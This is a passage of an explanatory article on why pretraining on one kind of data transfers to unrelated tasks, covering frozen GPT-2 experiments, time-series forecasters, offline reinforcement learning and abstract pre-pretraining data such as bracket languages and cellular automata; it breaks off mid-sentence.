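# What carries over from unrelated pretraining, and how language models come to do arithmetic

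## Transfer, untaught arithmetic and the question of shared structure

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and then training it further on another. The two tasks are usually obviously related, as when a network that already sorts photographs by subject is trained to classify medical scans. Researchers have also found that training a language model, a network that predicts text, can help it learn tasks with no obvious connection to language. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web text, kept nearly all of its weights fixed, and trained only the small parts around them on problems that involve no language. The text-trained network learned to compare two short strings of bits in about a fortieth of the training steps that the same network needed with random weights. It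 learned no faster than the random network on a protein problem or on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to classify.

The other observation is that language models can add, although their pretraining consists only of predicting the next piece of text, with no separate addition exercises. Memory alone seems a poor explanation, because there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and a model can't recall the sum of a pair that no document contains. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites several groups that analysed pretrained models and found recognisable addition circuits, which are sets of components that together compute the sum.

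Both findings could mean that training on one kind of data builds structure that is useful elsewhere. There are also more mundane explanations, and at least one accounts for a fair part of the evidence. To tell them apart, we need some idea of what is inside the network.

### How a transformer works and learns

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words and short runs of digits. Meta's Llama 3, for instance, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so 417 is one symbol, and nothing in that symbol shows that the number is odd or ends in 7.

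The first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector (768 numbers long in the small version of GPT-2). The vector then goes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens by computing a weight for each earlier token and adding a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's vector separately. A small rescaling step, the layer norm, keeps the vectors in a steady range. After the last block, an unembedding layer turns each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

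Each attention or MLP layer reads from its input vector through a linear projection and adds its result to that vector instead of replacing it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the inner workings of these models, calls the running sum the residual stream. An early layer can therefore leave information in the stream for a much later one to use, and a mechanism may be spread over several layers.

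Before any training the weights are random. GPT-2's default recipe draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training then lowers the next-token loss, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of how improbable the model found each token, given those before it. Every training step nudges all the trainable weights in the direction that reduces L. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would have a perplexity of 49,152 and a loss of about 10.8.

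If unrelated pretraining leaves perplexity unchanged, that is only weak evidence that nothing carried over, because perplexity is an average over the whole text and can miss a gain in one skill. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small language models briefly on an abstract symbol task before the usual text, using about 1% of the training tokens. Perplexity on text was about the same as without this warm-up, or slightly worse. But after further training on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts, the smaller model scored 3.9 points higher with the warm-up than without it on F1, a measure of how far its answers overlap with the correct ones.

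Pretraining is the long first run on a large general data set. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller set, for a particular purpose, and the experimenter may let all the weights move or freeze most of them. In both cases, transfer is the gain in speed or final performance over a network without the earlier training. Some of the ability that seems to come from pretraining comes from the architecture instead. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers with random inner layers can learn arithmetic and memorisation tasks when training changes only their input and output embeddings. The random network of Lu and colleagues also solved the bit-comparison task perfectly, though it took much longer than the pretrained one.

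### The parameter-space conjecture

Numendil (2022) offered a bolder reading of these results in *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 3 August and marked as speculative. The post started from four papers. Three reported that transformers pretrained on language generalise better than expected, in two cases to problems quite unlike language. The fourth used no language, and found that sampling an image data set to imitate certain statistics of text improved a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Numendil hypothesised that well-trained transformers, whatever their task, "occupy the same relatively small subspace of parameter space", and that most of the steps in a training run from scratch go into reaching that subspace, with relatively few going into learning the task itself.

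Parameter space here has one dimension for every weight, so that a whole network is a single point in it and training is a path. If both hypotheses hold, transfer between unrelated tasks is no mystery: pretraining has already covered most of the distance. They would also lead one to expect large savings almost everywhere, and a fortyfold speed-up on one task beside none on another does not look like that. (The frozen experiment is a poor test of the second hypothesis, however. The random network in it kept its inner weights fixed too, and so never travelled anywhere.)

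The meaning of "the same region" is also less clear than it seems. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their connections, moves the network to a different point in parameter space without changing the function it computes. Two networks could therefore share every mechanism and still be far apart, unless one corrects for such relabelling or starts both from common weights. Later work has taken up versions of the idea. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, claim that networks of one architecture share a low-dimensional subspace across tasks. They base this on over 1,200 models, 500 of them adaptations of a single base model, and say that their theory does not prove it. Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets*, make the more local claim that specialists in many tasks lie densely around the weights of large, well-pretrained models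 and are rare around small or undertrained ones.

Numendil went further and inferred that a sparser, far more efficient architecture must exist inside today's models, since children learn language from much less text. A commenter, zoop, objected that a compact way of storing what a model has learned does not necessarily take less data to learn. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the two hypotheses, which are about where training leads. Why training would lead there remains an open question.

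### Four rival explanations

Four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Not all of them apply to both observations. For example, a better starting scale might explain why a network learns quickly, but not how a trained model gets a sum right.

**Better scale.** Deep networks learn slowly, or not at all, when their initial weights are the wrong size, and perhaps almost any training brings the weights into a workable range. On this account, pretraining helps only because it changes the size of the weights, and what the network learned about text doesn't matter. The gain should then remain if the trained weights are replaced with random ones of the same mean and spread, or shuffled within each layer.

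The scale of the pretrained weights sometimes explains the benefit. When Lu and colleagues gave a random network the layer-by-layer mean and standard deviation of GPT-2's weights, it recalled bit strings perfectly, as GPT-2's own weights did, while an ordinary random network managed 75.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced accuracy to 56.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary random network and 68.2% for GPT-2's weights. The best numbers for the scale explanation are in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022), which measured how much of the gap between a random network and a text-pretrained one different starting points closed, on average over six tasks that included summarisation and code translation. Pretraining on a toy task, copying a sequence without its repeated symbols, closed 65% of the gap. Random weights with only the means and standard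 deviations of the toy-trained model closed 39%, which is three fifths of the toy task's benefit without any learned arrangement of weights. Lowering a single number, the initial setting of the layer norms before attention, closed 21%.

More recent tests, in which all the weights keep training, support it less. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, pretrained small transformers on sequences from simple algorithms and then shuffled the weights within each layer. Accuracy on the follow-up tasks dropped sharply, and adding random noise to the weights also lowered it quickly. Shinnick and colleagues tested both shuffled and redrawn weights on a puzzle that requires following a chain of up to four links. Both did better than an ordinary random start but much worse than the intact weights, especially on longer chains. These results suggest that scale helps, but how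 much depends on the task.

Shuffling keeps every value in a layer but destroys all relations between them, including broad properties of the weight matrix that might make training easier without being a mechanism for anything. A failed shuffle therefore shows that the arrangement matters, but not what it does.

**General mechanisms.** Training may build mechanisms that many tasks can use, such as copying a token from earlier in the sequence or matching one item against another. Numendil's candidate was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. If this explanation is right, shuffling the weights should destroy the gain, and so should disabling the mechanism. The gain should also depend on what the first task made the network compute, and appear only on later tasks that need the same computation.

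Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task of retrieving one value from a list of 30 labelled values. The benefit vanished when they scrambled the bracket sequences before pretraining. A cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule, was better preparation than brackets for adding numbers with their digits reversed. If the full explanation were that every well-trained transformer reaches the same region, it would be hard to see why the choice of pretraining data should matter so much.

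The cleanest comparison is between Shinnick and colleagues' warm-up task and a variant with identical input sequences. In both, the model sees a series of instructions to add symbols to a memory or remove them, and must state what is left at the end. In the original, the memory is a stack, so a removal takes the newest symbol, and "add A, add B, remove, add C" leaves A and C. In the variant it is a queue, so a removal takes the oldest symbol, and the same instructions leave B and C. Training on the stack task helped models with questions that chain facts together, while training on the queue task left them worse off than no warm-up. We would expect this if the computation matters, but nobody has yet shown which mechanism the stack task builds, or why following a chain of facts should need it.

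**Shared statistics.** Two data sets may share statistical regularities, so that models trained on either one learn similar internal vectors without needing a general-purpose mechanism. If so, we would expect similar vectors even in networks of very different design, and we would expect the vectors to change when the statistics of the data change.

Numbers are the best case for shared structure. *Convergent Evolution* reports that the vectors for number tokens contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and that these appear in transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings. They appear even in raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) adds that number embeddings from different language models match one another more closely than embeddings of random word pieces do. But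 models may share a pattern that serves no purpose. In an LSTM, one of the recurrent networks that Fu and colleagues trained, the ten-number pattern was stronger than in a transformer trained on the same text. A simple classifier could easily read a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors, but did no better than guessing with the LSTM's.

Shuffling cannot distinguish between shared statistics and general mechanisms, because it destroys both learned vectors and learned mechanisms. Changing the data can help. When Jiang and colleagues moved from abstract sequences to real text, they reset the token embeddings to random values because the two vocabularies were unrelated. The model still benefited, so what carried over must lie in the intermediate layers rather than in the vectors for particular symbols. The stack and the queue are also evidence against the simplest form of the statistical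 explanation, because their inputs have exactly the same statistics.

A task that seems new to a model may already have been in its pretraining data. Hastings, another commenter on Numendil's post, asked whether models can pick up a task from about five examples in a prompt only if the original data contained that task. This is a natural suspicion for arithmetic, because text scraped from the web is full of sums, price lists and school exercises. If the model is looking answers up, its accuracy on a given sum should follow how often that sum occurs in the corpus, and deleting the relevant passages should remove the ability. A model with a real procedure for adding should do about as well on sums that were not in the corpus.

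This objection mostly doesn't apply to abstract pretraining data, because the experimenter wrote the program that generated them and knows that they contain no questions about the world. It is harder to rule out for arithmetic in ordinary language models. In a middle case, the corpus contains many sums but not the one being tested, and the model has learned a general method from those examples. Finding sums in the training text is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has a general method. One also needs to know which sums were there and how the model handles one that was not.

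## From text to images, proteins, control and time series

If the layers that do most of a network's computing are frozen, whatever they contribute to a new task was already in them, either from pretraining or from the architecture. Lu and colleagues built their experiment on this idea and drew two main conclusions, one of which no longer held up by the end of the year.

### Frozen GPT-2 on seven tasks

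Lu and colleagues froze the attention and MLP layers in all twelve blocks of the small version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the scale and offset of each layer norm, and the positional embeddings, which are vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence. For CIFAR-10, these parts hold about 107,000 weights, or 0.086% of the network. The input layer treats each token separately and the output layer reads only the last token's vector, so information can pass between tokens only through the attention layers, which kept the weights they learned from text.

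Two of the seven tasks use strings of bits. In bit memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half the bits hidden, and must restore the original. In bit XOR, it receives two strings of five bits and must determine whether the bits at each position differ. ListOps consists of nested expressions, such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3)), each with a single-digit answer.

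Three tasks use images. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), the network receives each image as 64 patches of four by four pixels. In a harder version of CIFAR-10, here called "sequential CIFAR-10", it receives the same photographs in greyscale, one pixel at a time, as 1,024 tokens. In the remaining task, remote homology, the network receives a protein as a string of amino acids and predicts which of 1,195 folds it has. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training set.

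The table compares frozen GPT-2 with the same network frozen at random weights. The last column gives the random network's training steps divided by GPT-2's.

| Task | Text-trained, frozen | Random, frozen | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 4× |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 40× |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 3× |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 4× |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | none |
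| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 36.1% | 2× |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9.3% | none |

The text-trained network finished with higher accuracy even on CIFAR-10 and the protein task, the two tasks where it showed no speed-up.

The random transformer's scores reflect its architecture. Lu and colleagues also took a random LSTM of the same depth, added some of the transformer's design features, and froze it in the same way. It reached only 16.7% on ListOps and 43.5% on CIFAR-10.

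A frozen transformer pretrained on labelled photographs beat GPT-2 on both image tasks, reaching 72.5% on CIFAR-10 and 43.0% on the sequential version. But it scored only 7.5% on the protein task, worse than random weights. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both are sequences of discrete units that follow a kind of grammar. They may be right, but the protein accuracies are low and seem to come from single runs, so the evidence is weak.

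Their bolder conclusion was that the frozen network performs about as well as a transformer trained in full on the target task. It scored 38.4% against 38% on ListOps, for example, and 72.1% against 70.3% on CIFAR-10. These scores are not directly comparable, though. The 72.1% comes from a 36-layer GPT-2 and the 70.3% from a three-layer transformer, because the deeper one was hard to train from scratch. The ListOps figure for full training comes from another group's paper. When Lu and colleagues unfroze all twelve layers of the pretrained network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%, which made freezing look like an advantage.

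### What a learning-rate sweep changed

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for every task except the protein one. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They ran each setting three times and chose the best rate on separate validation data, which Lu and colleagues' code did not use. When all the layers are trained, 0.001 is just below the rate at which accuracy collapses. On sequential CIFAR-10, any lower rate in the sweep would have reversed the ranking of frozen and unfrozen networks. On ListOps, each rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 put the four kinds of network in a different order.

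They also found that ListOps had been impossible to solve as Lu and colleagues presented it. The expressions run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but the software cut them off at 512, and it dropped the closing brackets because they are neither letters nor digits. A network can't evaluate a nested expression if it can't tell where the inner lists end. All the ListOps accuracies in the original experiment therefore measure how well a network guesses from damaged input. Rothermel and colleagues repaired both faults and obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

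| Starting weights | What they trained | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sequential CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small parts only | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text | Small parts only | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random | Everything | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text | Everything | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The claim that a frozen text-trained transformer does as well as one trained in full did not hold up. The frozen model did worse on all four tasks, by 11.5 points on both ListOps and ordinary CIFAR-10. Text-trained layers still beat random layers when both stayed frozen, though the advantage shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST and grew from 2.5 points to 10.5 on sequential CIFAR-10.

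When all the weights are trained, starting from a text-pretrained model still helps on sequential CIFAR-10, by 5.8 points according to the paper's table (4.8 according to its text). It also helps slightly on MNIST, but makes no clear difference on ListOps or ordinary CIFAR-10. The pretrained model scores 1.3 points lower on ListOps, but both scores have standard errors of nearly a point.

It is less certain how much of the speed-ups remains. Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the bit tasks, because transformers had already solved them perfectly, so the fortyfold speed-up on bit XOR was measured only with one learning rate shared by both networks. How much of it would remain if each network had its own best rate can't be determined from these two papers. On the tasks that Rothermel and colleagues did repeat, they counted the steps each network needed to match the performance of the frozen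 text-trained network. The frozen random network never matched it. Both fully trained networks reached that performance in fewer steps than the frozen text-trained network did, and the one that started from text was the fastest on every task except ListOps.

The two versions of CIFAR-10 are the most informative pair in the table because their photographs differ only in colour. Text-trained weights gave no gain when the network received 64 patches and could train fully, but gave several points when it received 1,024 single pixels. Perhaps text pretraining leaves attention layers good at relating distant positions in a long sequence, which matters more when each token carries almost no information. Knowledge about the contents of pictures can't explain the difference, and neither can sequence length alone, since ListOps sequences are just as long and showed no gain. Rothermel and colleagues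 left open which properties of a task determine whether text pretraining helps.

### Learning to control from a record of past actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn reward. In the offline version, the system has only a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. The Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, turns this into a problem much like language modelling. It writes the record as a sequence,

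(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …),

where sₜ is the state of the game or robot at time t, aₜ is the action taken, and R̂ₜ is the total reward from time t until the end. A transformer learns to predict the actions. To use it afterwards, one fills in a high value for R̂ and the current state, and carries out the action that the network predicts.

The original Decision Transformer starts from random weights. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) started from networks pretrained on text. One was a tiny three-layer transformer, the same size as the original, which they trained on Wikipedia articles for six hours. The other was GPT-2. They tested both on nine data sets of simulated running, hopping and walking robots, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. The Wikipedia network averaged 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1, compared with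 74.7 for the original. Both pretrained networks also had higher mean scores on four Atari games, but scores varied widely between runs. On Breakout, the Wikipedia network scored 280 with a reported variation of 64, against 267.5 without pretraining.

The gain in training time was larger. On the walking robot, the Wikipedia network converged in 43 minutes and GPT-2 in 87, while the original took 194. The paper's summary reports a speedup of three to six times, but its table of training times shows a little over four times for the Wikipedia network and between two and three times for GPT-2, which has far more weights to update at each step.

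These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the text. Reid and colleagues timed the original with its authors' code and the pretrained networks with their own, so part of the difference in speed may come from the code. They copied the original's scores from the earlier publication. The pretrained networks also had two extra objectives at the start of training. One pulled the vectors for states and actions towards the word embeddings of GPT-2 or the Wikipedia network, and the other continued training on text.

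Reid and colleagues made one comparison with a different source of pretraining. ImageGPT has the same design as GPT-2 but learned to predict pixels, and both networks had seen roughly ten billion tokens. As a starting point for robot control, ImageGPT averaged 3.7, and in some runs it did worse than random actions. This result conflicts with Numendil's conjecture that all well-trained transformers occupy the same useful region of parameter space. But ImageGPT's training never converged, and they had taken their settings from the Decision Transformer. Given the learning-rate episode, a failure to converge under borrowed settings is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

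*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024) also use networks trained on text. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) examines how the kind of pretraining data matters in the same setting. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the two-stage training but replaces Wikipedia with synthetic data and, as the title states, still finds a benefit. This result is consistent with transfer, but it weakens the idea that control tasks benefit from something specific to language.

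### Forecasters that work as well without their language model

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use. By 2024, several popular forecasting methods were built around a pretrained language model. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods by removing the language model. OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, while Time-LLM uses Meta's much larger LLaMA. The researchers built three simplified versions of each method. One passed the encoded series straight to the output layer, another replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single transformer block.

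They measured two kinds of error on 13 data sets, which makes 26 comparisons per method. At least one simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts make the original methods look worse than they were, because each had to beat three simplified versions at once. If all four versions were equally good, one of the simplified ones would come first about 19 or 20 times out of 26 by chance. So the result for OneFitsAll is what we'd expect if the language model made no difference, whereas Time-LLM seems to have done better without it. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather data set, against about two minutes for the simplified versions.

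Removing a language model and resetting its weights to random values are different tests, because a large network might be unnecessary for a small data set even if its text-trained weights are better than random ones. Tan and colleagues also tested random weights in CALF and reported that they did better. In 16 comparisons between four variants, a randomly initialised model trained in full won eight and the ordinary pretrained version won three. But ordinary CALF keeps its language model frozen and trains only small additions to it, so the comparison changes both the starting weights and how much of the network is trained.

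Their table also contains a cleaner contrast, in which the language model is frozen in both cases and nothing is added to it. The text-trained weights beat the random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by more than about 3%. As in the image experiments, frozen text-trained layers do better than frozen random layers, and full training on the target task can make up the difference.

Two further tests in the paper found no benefit from the language models. Scrambling the input series raised their errors about as much as a simple model's, though it should have hurt them more if text pretraining had taught them to use order. With only a tenth of the training data, where prior knowledge should help most, Time-LLM did about as well as its version without a language model, and CALF mostly did worse than its own.

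Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, objected that such tests were too small and too similar to the training data to reveal a benefit. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 data sets together, then tested them on held-out parts of ten of these and on seven new data sets. With the language model frozen, text-trained weights beat random weights on all 17. But the frozen random model also did worse than no language model on all 17, so it was hindering the forecasts. The frozen pretrained model beat a forecaster with no language model on six of the ten familiar data sets and six of the seven new ones.

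When Qiu and colleagues let the language model train, pretrained weights beat random ones on seven of the ten familiar data sets and five of the seven new ones. The advantage is real but moderate, and some of it may not come from transfer to numbers. Each series came with a written description of its source and statistics, and better descriptions improved the forecasts. A language model that has learned English can already use these descriptions, which a randomly initialized model has to learn to do from scratch.

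### A lasting advantage or only a quick start

Two studies compare pretrained and random weights in the same network without written descriptions, and their results differ after long training. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) used T5, Google's family of language models, with 60 to 770 million weights. The loss of the randomly initialised networks levelled off early, while that of the text-trained ones kept falling until the end of training. The researchers concluded that no amount of extra data would let the random networks catch up.

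The advantage held for all three sizes and for three ways of encoding the measurements. But a model that was better at language was not always a better starting point. Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, is better than T5 at language tasks, but it was a worse starting point for forecasting throughout, and worse than random weights for the first six million tokens.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, found that text pretraining gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, a temporary advantage in forecasting. They sorted each measurement into one of 1,024 bins and represented each bin with the ID of an existing vocabulary token, so a temperature might have the ID of a punctuation mark. After 128 steps of training all weights, the pretrained network had an error of 49.5 on a standard score for probabilistic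 forecasts (the CRPS, where lower is better), compared with 151.8 for a randomly initialised network. By step 4,096 the two had similar errors. The appendix concludes that text pretraining speeds up the optimisation without changing where it ends.

The early advantage was also smaller for longer forecasts. For predictions 64 steps ahead, again after 128 training steps, the error was 119.0 with text-trained weights and 168.9 without them. Text-trained weights made almost no difference in two of the three lower-compute training schemes that Roger and colleagues tried.

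The two results may conflict less than their titles suggest, since the studies used different models, data and training lengths. The claim that randomly initialized networks can never catch up is extrapolated from a loss curve that had gone flat, which can happen because of the learning-rate schedule as well as the initialization. So far there is good evidence that pretraining speeds up early training, but not that it gives a permanent advantage.

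### What happens inside the network during the switch

Roger and colleagues also measured why the text-trained network learns faster. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, its gradient. If different examples push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel when the optimiser averages them. For 32 series with gradients g₁, …, g₃₂, the measure of agreement is the average cosine between pairs,

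alignment = average of cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) over all i ≠ j,

which is 1 when all examples push the same way and about 0 when the directions are unrelated. The text-trained network had high alignment at the very first step, and its loss began to fall at once. In the random network alignment stayed near zero until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, and only then did the loss start to fall.

This describes the head start well but doesn't identify what in the weights produces it. A network whose weights merely have a better scale might also get consistent gradients sooner, and Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of scale from the other effects of pretraining. The control that copies only the statistics of the pretrained weights would help separate them.

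They also argue that the network needs only a small adjustment to move from text to measurements. Their evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable correction of low rank, here 4 or 8, that can act along only a few directions. When both networks were trained in full, the random network needed 6.8 times as many steps as the text-trained one to reach a given error. The text-trained network kept most of this advantage when it was trained with LoRA in its attention layers alone, as the fully trained random network still needed 5.2 times as many steps.

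The success of a restricted update does not prove, however, that the network already contained the solution. According to the same appendix, random networks also reached similar errors by step 4,096 under all the training schemes, including those with LoRA and the one that trained only the input and output layers. If small corrections to a random network are eventually enough, it is less remarkable that they are enough for a pretrained one. The pretrained network's advantage is again that it reaches those errors sooner.

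The internal vectors of the two networks did change in different ways. Roger and colleagues tracked their effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors really use. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and it reaches the full dimension of the model's vectors, 1,024, if the variation is spread evenly. In the random network, its average over layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. In the text-trained network, the average started near 50 and settled near 27, though it rose in the middle layers. The random network first had to compress its scattered vectors into a usable form, while the pretrained one started with a compact form and rearranged it. Retraining also made the pretrained network lose some of its language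 ability. When Roger and colleagues fed it ordinary text afterward, the effective rank of its vectors had dropped from about 165 to about 25, and its perplexity had risen.

Despite these different routes, the trained networks represented simple waves in related ways. Their middle layers scored between 0.855 and 0.988 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale and has a maximum of 1. But the random network represented a sine wave as a clean arc mostly contained in two directions, while the pretrained network spread it over many more.

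Roger and colleagues tested whether the useful patterns exist in a language model before any training on measurements. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the model and trained one linear map to turn each token's vectors into a single number, so that every passage became a curve. They trained the map to make each curve resemble at least one of 10,000 real time series, while discouraging the curves from all having the same shape. The curves' closest matches included 686 different series, compared with 54 when the network had random weights and 4 when random tokens replaced the text.

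So real text in a trained model produces varied, series-like curves, a difference from the controls. But the map had 28,672 adjustable weights, and each curve could match whichever series lay closest, so some resemblance was bound to appear. In a stricter test, curves were matched to the first half of a series, and the rest of each curve was used as a forecast. The average error was 16% lower than that of repeating the last value, but a few large successes produced that gain, and the curves gave the better forecast in only 37% of cases.

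Switching off parts of the model gives more direct evidence. Roger and colleagues took a version in which only the input and output layers had been trained on time series, leaving the language model's layers in between unchanged. They switched off its 448 attention heads and 28 MLP layers one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on repeating waves and on other series. One attention head and the MLP in the same early block stood out. Switching them off separately raised the loss on repeating waves by 4.5 and 5.75. Switching off both raised it by 15.5, about 50% more than the sum of the separate increases, while the loss on other series rose by only 2.4. The two components evidently work together, using weights learned entirely from text.

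It is less clear that they do the same job in language. When Roger and colleagues switched off these two and three other components while the model read Wikipedia, the worst-affected passages often contained lists and repeated sentence patterns. But the average loss rose by 4.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 90, and loss rose substantially even on the least affected passages. Damage this large could come from disabling something the model needs for all text, and Roger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

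*Feature Geometry of Language Models Transfer Across Modalities to Time Series*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the same gradient pattern and the same early pair of components in the same model. It appears to describe the same line of experiments, so it does not count as an independent replication. It is also more cautious, calling the shared components candidates for what carries over. Roger and colleagues cite work in which frozen image networks forecast time series, so even if these components do carry over, text may be only one of several kinds of data that can produce them.

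## From brackets, automata and logic to text, code and images

Transfer can also run in the opposite direction, from data with no meaning to human language. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained LSTMs on music, Java code or strings of brackets, then froze the recurrent layers and trained only new word embeddings on Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random sequences. Bracket pairs nested inside one another, like clauses in a sentence, helped about as much as pairs without nesting, so nesting alone could not explain the gain.

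Later experiments use transformers and usually train all the weights. The model trains briefly on abstract data, a phase called pre-pretraining, and then trains on text or code as usual. The gains are often large for so little abstract data. Researchers disagree about which property of that data produces the gains and how much of the gain remains after long training on text.

### How researchers generate the abstract data

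A short program generates each source, so researchers can make as much of it as they need and know its rules exactly.

| Source | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | One kind of bracket, always closed | `((()))` |
| k-Dyck | k kinds of bracket, correctly nested | `([{}])` |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | k kinds of bracket, which may cross | `([{])}` |
| Copying | A string, then the same string again | `123123` |
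| Set | Drop repeated symbols | `7 2 7 5 2 → 7 2 5` |
| Sort | Put numbers in ascending order | `7 2 5 → 2 5 7` |
| Union | Join two lists and drop repeats | `3 1 + 1 4 → 3 1 4` |
| Rule 110 | Update each cell from itself and its two neighbours | `00010 → 00110` |

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared the three bracket languages and copying. Their program builds a string by opening or closing a bracket with equal probability at each step. The two languages with several kinds of bracket use 64 kinds. All three bracket languages have the same distribution of nesting depths, so depth can't explain any difference between them. Jiang and colleagues also used brackets, along with the set, sort, union and stack tasks and Rule 110, a cellular automaton with one fixed rule. Their sequences have at most 128 tokens. When a task has an input and an output, the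 model learns only from its errors on the output.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave every sequence a rule of its own. They start with a grid of 12 by 12 cells whose edges wrap around, and put a random digit from 0 to 9 in each cell. A tiny neural network with random weights, which nobody trains, then computes each cell's next digit from the three-by-three block around it. The same network updates the grid again and again, and the next sequence gets a new network. To turn a grid into tokens, the program cuts it into 36 patches of two by two cells and reads the four digits of each patch as one number,

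token = p₀ + 10p₁ + 100p₂ + 1,000p₃,

so that a patch with the digits 3, 1, 4 and 0 becomes token 413. With its start and end markers, a grid takes up 38 tokens, and a sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 53 successive states. The model can predict the next state only if it works out from the earlier ones which rule is in force.

Some random rules produce trivially predictable grids. Lee and colleagues therefore compress every sequence with gzip, a common program that exploits repetition. In most experiments, they keep only sequences whose compressed size is more than half the original.

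In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal proofs. They collected 247 rules of inference from propositional logic, syllogistic logic, and first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Their program works backwards from a goal. For the goal "Q or P", it might apply a rule called constructive dilemma, which supplies the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". It can then derive any of these from further premises, using at most ten rule applications in total. The steps in reverse order form a proof. The model receives the premises, the goal and the lines so far, and learns to write the next line.

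These proofs are valid but often roundabout. In one published example, the first, third and fifth lines are the same formula. A model trained on such data gets a lot of practice applying rules and keeping track of symbols, but probably not much planning a proof.

### The expressivity hypothesis

Hu and colleagues tried to predict which sources would help, and they took their first condition from linguistics. Human sentences have hierarchical structure, with clauses inside other clauses, and nested brackets are the standard formal model of this. A few constructions, such as some in Swiss German, also have dependencies that cross, and k-Shuffle Dyck imitates these. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had already found in 2023 that crossing brackets transferred better to language than nested ones.

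The second condition is about what a transformer can learn. Some languages that look simple to a linguist are impossible for transformers to recognise in general. C-RASP is a small formal programming language built around counting. If a C-RASP program can define a language, some transformer can recognise it. Whether C-RASP can define a language also predicts whether transformers trained on short strings from it will handle longer ones.

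Brackets show where the limit lies. To check a 1-Dyck string, a program needs only a running count,

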